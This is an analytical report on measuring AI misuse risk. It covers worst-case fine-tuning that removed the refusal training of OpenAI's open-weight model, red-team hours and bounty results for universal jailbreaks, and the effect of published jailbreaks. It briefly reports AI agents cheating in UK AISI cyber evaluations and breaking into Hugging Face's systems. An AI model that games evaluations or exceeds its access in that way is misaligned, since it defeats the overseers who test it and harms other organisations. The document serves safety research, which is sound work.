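Before OpenAI released an open-weight model in August 2025, its researchers tried to make it as dangerous as an attacker could. The usual practice had been to check how often the released version refused harmful requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that a determined attacker wouldn't use that version. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which accompanied the release, sets the standard as "a reasonable range of ways a malicious party could feasibly modify the model".

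Wallace and colleagues started with an attacker's skills and resources rather than a specific plot. They assumed a technically skilled group with millions of dollars' worth of computing time, enough to retrain an existing model but not to build a similar one from scratch. Such a group could train the model to stop refusing requests, then train it further in biology or hacking. The researchers did both, using OpenAI's own training methods.

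Retraining easily undid the model's refusal training, cutting refusals of unsafe requests to almost zero with little loss of ability. On one set of questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer. After retraining, it scored above the human expert baseline of about 20%. Testing only the released model's ordinary behaviour would have missed this risk.

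The retrained model was still worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures, and it scored below o3, one of OpenAI's closed models at the time, on all but one of OpenAI's own biology tests. The hacking version also did worse than o3 and, without hints, failed every exercise on a simulated computer network. OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that even the retrained model did not reach the company's "High" level of risk in either field, and OpenAI released the original model.

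The test assumes an attacker with OpenAI's training methods, which most real attackers don't have, but some of its other assumptions make the attacker weaker than real ones. Wallace and colleagues used fairly small training sets and simple tools, and acknowledge that better ones might have brought out more ability. Real attackers can keep working on the model with newer methods for as long as they like. They also don't all need millions of dollars, because once someone publishes a version that doesn't refuse, others can download it. Such versions of several earlier open-weight models were already available.

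OpenAI also asked how much the release would add to what attackers already had. On most of the biology tests, another open-weight model already scored about as well. The researchers hadn't retrained the other models, so their comparison probably overstated what the new model added. Wallace and colleagues also point out a weakness in judging each release only by what it adds. If ten successive releases each raise a dangerous ability by 10%, no single increase looks important, but together they multiply the ability by about 2.6. They therefore recommend considering the total risk as well as the increase.

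### Unlikely attacks that AI could make cheap

Some attacks have been rare because few people both wanted to carry them out and knew how. *Dark Speculation (2025)* applies this argument to biological weapons and credits it to the AI policy analyst Holden Karnofsky. Suppose one adult in a million would want to make such a weapon, one in 10,000 has the skill, and the two traits are unrelated. Among five billion adults, 5,000 would have the desire, but the expected number with both is only 0.5. If AI gave the skill to just 1% of those 5,000, about 50 people would have both. A ranking based on past attacks would miss this increase because those attacks happened when the skill was scarce.

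Making a weapon also takes physical work, which a chatbot cannot do. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds (2026)* models a biological attack as a series of stages that must all succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage. It argues that even very large improvements in the informational stages may not raise the overall chance much while the physical stages remain very difficult.

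This is true of the absolute chance of success but not of the relative one. Suppose planning succeeds 20% of the time, laboratory work 1% and troubleshooting 50%, for an overall chance of 0.1%. If AI made planning and troubleshooting certain to succeed, the overall chance would be 1%. That is still low, but ten times higher than before, which matters if a success could kill a great many people. The paper also warns that automated laboratories and DNA synthesis could turn some physical barriers into informational ones.

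The best direct evidence on novices is a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). It gave 153 people with little laboratory experience tasks resembling work in virology. Of these, 77 could use AI models from mid-2025, and the other 76 had only the internet. Four people in the AI group completed the core tasks, compared with five in the internet-only group. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. Neither the difference in overall completion nor those on individual tasks were statistically significant.

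The result counts against the claim that chatbots of that period could turn most novices into competent virologists. But there were only nine successes in total, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. A later analysis of the pooled tasks estimated that the success rate was most likely about 1.4 times as high with chatbot access, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI models are also more than a year old, and the trial measured the average effect on recruited volunteers. The people who matter most for misuse may be unusually persistent or already have some training.

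*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity (2026)* recommends measuring AI's effect separately for different kinds of attacker. Lone actors mostly gain information but still have to do the physical work, while organised groups can share skills and equipment. A laboratory insider may be able to bypass checks that would stop an outsider. States gain relatively less because they are already capable, although a small improvement may matter more in their hands. A trial with novices therefore can't show that biological misuse in general is unlikely.

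In hacking, nearly all the work takes place on a computer, and an attacker can often fail and try again with little loss. Wallace and colleagues estimated that their hacking model would need about 367 attempts at each professional-level puzzle to solve 75% of them. That many attempts might be practical for someone privately searching published code for flaws, but would probably deter an intruder trying to stay unnoticed on a live network.

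AI models have since become much better at such tasks. In the best Cybench result that Murray and colleagues used, from autumn 2025, a model solved 55% of the puzzles. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 could solve nearly all of them given 30 attempts at each. But real networks are harder than puzzles, and the counts of exploited flaws in 2026 give only mixed evidence that actual attacks have changed.

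These gains in skill make it risky to keep using an old list of unrealistic attacks. Murray and colleagues left out amateur attacks on critical infrastructure because amateurs generally can't carry them out, but AI may be changing that. Their method is also poorly suited to adding such attacks back, because it estimates how much AI multiplies an existing risk. If no amateurs currently attack infrastructure, the estimate will be zero whatever the multiplier.

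## Measuring what it costs to get past AI safeguards

If AI supplies a once-rare skill that an attack requires, a developer can keep the attack difficult only by making that help hard to get. The developer therefore needs to know how much effort it takes to break its safeguards. Developers more often publish the share of a fixed set of attack prompts that their model refuses.

### What a refusal rate leaves out

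GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September 2026, refused 91.5% of requests in the company's tests of jailbreaks for cyberattacks, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%.

This is progress on those tests, but it doesn't show how much work an attacker has to do. The attacks that still get through could all use one jailbreak that anybody can copy from a website, or each could have taken an expert a week to write.

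The score also depends on who chose the attacks. OpenAI's safety report, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), explains that AI attackers wrote the prompts in its fixed jailbreak tests to defeat earlier models, so low scores for those models are expected. OpenAI tried to make the test fairer by taking half the prompts from an attacker it hadn't used to train Astra. The tests also leave out the separate classifiers that screen requests and answers in the public version, so they probably understate that version's overall protection.

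Defences that do well on fixed sets of attacks usually do much worse against adaptive attackers, as Nasr, Carlini and colleagues found for 12 published defences in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025).

OpenAI therefore also tests Astra against AI attackers that change their approach after each answer. Astra passes a test of n attempts only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. Gray Swan, a security company, used a similar measure to test whether instructions hidden in outside content could redirect an AI agent. With 15 attempts per scenario, attackers had an estimated success rate of 8.5% against Astra and 27.0% against Sol.

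The number of attempts reflects effort better than a refusal rate does, but it is still hard to convert into effort because one attempt might take a computer a second and another might take a person several days. As with rewording a refused request, further attempts also help only if the failures aren't all confined to the same few scenarios.

### From testers' hours to expected harm

Clymer and colleagues describe how a hypothetical developer could measure effort in hours and then estimate the harm that remains. They set this out as a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Their example concerns novices who want an AI assistant's help to cause large-scale harm. The developer has to show that the expected harm from the assistant stays below a threshold chosen in advance. It does this in five steps:

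1. Experts on the threat write a set of harmful requests that represents what a novice would need to ask.
2. Each member of a red team tries to get as many of the requests answered as possible. A grader scores every answer from 0 (useless) to 1 (as helpful as the same model without safeguards). This gives one curve per tester, showing requests fulfilled against hours spent.
3. The developer adds the time that testers would have lost to account bans.
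4. It combines the curves and extends them beyond the hours that the team worked.
5. It compares the required effort with the time that novices would be willing to spend, and calculates the expected harm.

The third step needs its own test. The developer tells testers when they would have lost an account and adds a penalty to their time, because actually banning them would leave them less time to look for weaknesses and make the results more erratic. To set the penalty, a second team tries to get new accounts past the identity checks, and experts adjust for illegal methods that the team can't use. For example, if a tester spends 5 hours getting ten requests answered and would have lost two accounts that take 8 hours each to replace, the developer records 21 hours.

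The fourth step is the least reliable. Suppose a tester gets 5 of 60 requests answered in 50 hours. Linear extrapolation gives 600 hours for all 60. But if the tester would have found a universal jailbreak in the sixtieth hour, the remaining requests might have taken only a few more hours. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that the extrapolation is difficult and recommend testing continuously instead of relying on a single long-range forecast.

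To calculate harm, write p(t) for a novice's chance of success after t days with an unprotected model, and q(t) for the chance with safeguards in place. The novice makes n requests a day, and getting r requests past the safeguards takes E(r) extra days. Then:

q(r/n + E(r)) = p(r/n).

A novice who makes two requests a day needs 30 days to make 60. If getting those requests past the safeguards takes another 20 days, the novice has the same chance of success after 50 days as they would have had after 30 with an unprotected model.

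The expected annual harm is

aD ∫ q(t) f(t) dt,

where a is the number of attempts a year, D is the damage from a successful one, and f(t) describes how long people are willing to keep trying. The developer repeats the calculation for a world without the assistant and subtracts the result. What is left is the harm that the assistant adds. (The paper's formula for the world without the assistant uses the curve for an unprotected one. This looks like a misprint, since the text defines a separate curve for that case.)

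### Who gives up and who is only delayed

In an invented example of the calculation, 100 people each year start a harmful project that takes 150 days without AI and 30 days with an unprotected model. One in 100 finished projects works and causes $1 billion of damage, so each finished project adds $10 million to the expected harm. The table shows how many people finish.

| Days a person will spend | People | No AI (150 days) | Unprotected model (30 days) | Safeguards add 20 days | Safeguards add 70 days |
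|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 40 | 30 | 0 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| 90 | 15 | 0 | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| 200 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Finished projects | | 5 | 50 | 20 | 5 |
| Expected annual harm | | $50 million | $500 million | $200 million | $50 million |

Safeguards that add 20 days deter the 30 people willing to spend 40 days on the project, but only delay the 20 who are more patient. This cuts the expected harm the model adds from $450 million a year to $150 million. Safeguards that add 70 days remove the rest of the added harm. Five people still finish, but they would also have finished without AI, 50 days later.

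Making safeguards harder to get past doesn't always reduce harm. If the developer strengthened its safeguards so that they added 50 days instead of 20, the project would take 80 days and the same 20 people would still finish it. A figure in hours therefore means little without an estimate of how long attackers will persist, which Clymer and colleagues get from a survey of experts.

The example leaves out the value of delay itself. In practice, an extra month gives the police and the developer more time to notice what somebody is doing.

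### Do the testers resemble the attackers?

The hypothetical developer tries to hire people who are better than novices at getting past the safeguards. It picks contractors for their technical skill, pays them a bonus for succeeding, and replaces those who do much worse than the others. None of them may own shares in the company or gain from the model's release. They can use any resource that a novice could, including black markets, and can start with whichever requests are easiest, whereas a real attacker needs particular answers in a particular order.

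Comparing individual attackers ignores how many there are. Suppose a contractor has a 2% chance of finding a universal jailbreak in a month, and an ordinary user who tries has a 0.01% chance. A team of 20 contractors would have about a one-in-three chance of finding one. Among 100,000 users who try, about ten would find one, and if any of them shared it, others could use it too.

Attackers may put in more effort than a red team does. To compensate, Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose giving the red team extra advantages, such as full knowledge of the safeguards, or loosening the safeguards to make them easier to beat. They also propose using a separate group inside the company or an outside partner as the red team, so that it is less likely to share blind spots with the people who design the safeguards.

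The red team runs a reverse stress test of the developer's safety case. It picks out an assumption the argument depends on, for instance that a classifier will notice anyone asking about a certain stage of making a biological weapon, and then searches for a situation in which the assumption fails.

OpenAI has given outsiders some of these advantages. BrainAI Pro's *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025) describes how the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) received tools and design details that OpenAI doesn't publish. The institute sent back more than a dozen vulnerability reports, some of which led to fixes.

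These advantages make the result harder to interpret, as they do when a bank's red team starts with a password. The team's hours are a cautious estimate of the time outsiders would need, which is useful for deciding whether to release a model but less so for estimating harm. Shah and colleagues say that red teaming can measure how difficult it is to reach a dangerous capability, but that "more research is needed to relate that to overall risk". Clymer and colleagues use a formula that attempts to relate the two, though they call it a toy model with highly uncertain parameters.

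### Do the requests cover what attackers will ask?

Experts can probably list the questions involved in one well-understood plot. But if there are many routes to the same harm, Clymer and colleagues suggest testing the tasks that should be hardest to guard, such as those that closely resemble harmless work. If testers can't get help even with those, they probably can't get it with the others. The developer still has to justify this inference with evidence or expert judgement.

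In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, UK AISI found that protection was uneven even within a single kind of misuse, and that models answered some malicious requests without a jailbreak. A test set that left out those requests would overstate the effort needed to get past the safeguards.

The formula also assumes that novices ask the same questions, in the same order, as they would with an unprotected model. An adaptive attacker would avoid asking the model the questions that are hardest to get answered. In the invented example, suppose 10 of the 60 requests account for 15 of the 20 days that the safeguards add. If a novice can find those ten answers elsewhere in 4 extra days, the safeguards add only 9 days. The project then takes 39 days, so the 30 people who were willing to spend 40 days can finish it.

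The method doesn't suit harms for which a novice needs only two or three answers, because there is little repeated effort to measure and one successful jailbreak may be enough. Clymer and colleagues concede that this kind of safety case is hard to make for such threats.

### When a method spreads

The most serious objection to measuring effort is that after one person works to find a method, everyone else may be able to use it without repeating that work. If somebody publishes a universal jailbreak for the model whose safeguards add 70 days, the added effort could fall to almost nothing, in which case fifty people a year would finish the project instead of five.

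Publication doesn't cause all this harm at once, because the project still takes time. Someone who starts on the day of publication needs 30 days, but people who have already started can finish sooner. For example, someone willing to spend 90 days may have reached day 80 of a 100-day project. The remaining fifth of the work now takes 6 days instead of 20, so they finish on day 86, within their limit.

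Clymer and colleagues simulate this with their own example settings. Novices start at random times, and on a chosen day the safeguards stop working completely. The risk takes about three months to rise above the threshold. The hypothetical developer has promised to correct any dangerous deployment within one month, by improving the safeguards or, in an extreme case, by restricting access to the model, which is soon enough in this simulation. They point out that one month would be far too late if a jailbreak let someone cause large-scale harm in a few days.

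They also assume that a published jailbreak doesn't change how many people try. This may be optimistic, since an easy method could attract people who wouldn't have tried a hard one. If the number of people in the invented example doubled to 200, with the same mix of patience, 100 would finish.

The effort needed to get past safeguards can also fall without anyone publishing a jailbreak. In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

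### Hours, prizes and breaks

UK AISI has published some of the clearest figures on the effort needed to get past safeguards. Its trends report, which draws on two years of testing according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025), compares two leading AI systems released six months apart. The institute's experts looked for universal jailbreaks that would get answers about biological misuse. They found one for the first system in 10 minutes using a publicly known weakness. They had to develop a new jailbreak for the second, which took over seven hours, about 40 times as long.

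Anthropic's figures come from bounties. In early 2025, the company reported that 183 people had spent over 3,000 hours attacking a prototype of its classifiers for prizes of up to $15,000. Nobody found a single method that got the model to answer all ten forbidden questions. Anthropic then ran an eight-level public challenge for about a week in February 2025, in which 339 people spent roughly 3,700 hours. Four of them passed every level, one with a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic paid out $55,000.

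In April 2026, OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first person to find one prompt that would get GPT-5.5 to answer five biology questions without setting off its moderation. Developments Today's *A bug bounty aimed at biology risk* (2026) reports that the offer covered only GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex desktop program. Testing was due to run from 28 April to 27 July, with smaller awards for partial success, according to Failure First's *AI Safety Research Digest* (2026). Both accounts date from the launch, so neither includes results.

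| Test | Effort or prize | Universal jailbreaks found |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, first system | 10 minutes of expert time | Yes, from a public weakness |
| UK AISI, second system | Over 7 hours of expert time | Yes, a new one |
| Anthropic, prototype | 183 people, over 3,000 hours, up to $15,000 | None |
| Anthropic, public challenge | 339 people, about 3,700 hours, $55,000 paid | One |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | $25,000 for the first | Not known at launch |

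Few of these figures are comparable, but UK AISI's two attack times are, because it attacked the same kind of safeguard in both cases and the resulting jailbreaks worked about equally well. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* overstates the finding when it describes the change as one "between model generations". The trends report doesn't name the two systems, and they may come from different companies.

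The bounty totals add together the time of everyone who took part, so they can't be compared directly with the seven hours. The average was about 16 hours per person for Anthropic's prototype and 11 for the public challenge. Whoever found the universal jailbreak in the challenge had only about a week. As with Schechter's rewards, an unclaimed prize shows that a product is expensive to break only if capable people thought the search was worth their time.

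In the invented example, seven extra hours would deter nobody, because they add about one working day to a 30-day project and even the least patient people who can finish it are willing to spend 40 days. But UK AISI expects a novice to need far longer than its experts did, and an attacker may also lose accounts or have to start again after a safeguard is repaired. The institute also warns that getting a model to comply may not indicate real risk, since the answer could be wrong or too technical for a novice to use.

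The 40-fold difference also comes from biology, one of the best-defended subjects. UK AISI often found safeguards much easier to get past in other areas, and some recent systems failed against basic, widely available jailbreaks. It has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested. More capable models weren't reliably harder to break. In data from a public competition, capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness, and the institute concludes that the amount of work the developer had put into its defences mattered most.

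### The burden on everyone else

A model that refuses everything could never be jailbroken, so any measure of the effort a jailbreak takes needs to be reported with how often the safeguards block legitimate requests. The prototype that withstood 3,000 hours of attacks refused too many harmless requests to be practical. Anthropic said that a later version increased refusals in ordinary use by only 0.38 percentage points.

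OpenAI says its biological safeguards aim to create "meaningful friction" for attackers, who would probably need repeated help across several stages of a project. In OpenAI's biology tests, Astra's safety score on the most severe requests was 0.998, up from 0.943 for Sol, but the share of harmless requests it wrongly refused rose from 1.1% to 2.2%. A biologist might notice this small increase. In the company's broader tests, however, Astra was less likely than earlier models to refuse harmless requests, so stronger safeguards don't always make a model less useful.

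Developers can also apply stricter safeguards to fewer people. Astra can refuse a wider range of requests with both good and bad uses when they come from accounts OpenAI considers high-risk. This spares most users, but how hard the safeguards are to get past then depends on how well the company identifies dangerous accounts. An attacker with a clean record avoids the stricter refusals, and a researcher whose work looks suspicious may be subject to them.

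Estimates can also be too cautious. Clymer and colleagues want developers to choose conservative values wherever they are uncertain, but warn that overdoing this risks "crying wolf". If a developer multiplies five factors together and each is twice its true value, the estimate will be 32 times too high, and the developer may withhold a useful model unnecessarily.

### Keeping a test up to date

A measurement of the effort needed to get past safeguards applies to one version of a model, with one set of safeguards, against the methods testers knew at the time. All three can change within weeks. New models also change what a test has to cover. In 2026, AI agents under test used methods their evaluators hadn't planned for, including cheating in all of UK AISI's cyber evaluations and breaking into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

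The developer in the safety case therefore has its red team keep searching for jailbreaks after the model's release. The team watches social media and black markets for new ones, and may spend months on one approach. The developer also pays outsiders who report jailbreaks, and buys them on the black market if the price falls to what a novice might spend. Every 24 hours, it retrains the model and its classifiers on the jailbreaks it has learned about.

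Daily repair is hard to test fairly because a tester with a universal jailbreak could get all 60 requests answered in an afternoon, before any repair took place, which would make repair look almost useless. A real novice, who has laboratory work or other tasks to do between questions, might benefit from only three answers a day. During the tests, the developer therefore makes repairs after every three successful requests as well as every 24 hours. The result then depends on the experts' judgement that three answers a day is all a novice can use.

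OpenAI already does some of this. It tests new models against jailbreaks that testers found in earlier ones, to see whether the old weaknesses remain fixed. It also attacks the new models again with its latest automated red team, which can find new weaknesses.

Developers can fix only the weaknesses they know about. Monitoring may reveal a jailbreak that someone has kept secret, but if they use it sparingly, it could keep working for a long time. Developers also cannot fix downloaded copies of an open-weight model, so they have to rely on what they measured before release.
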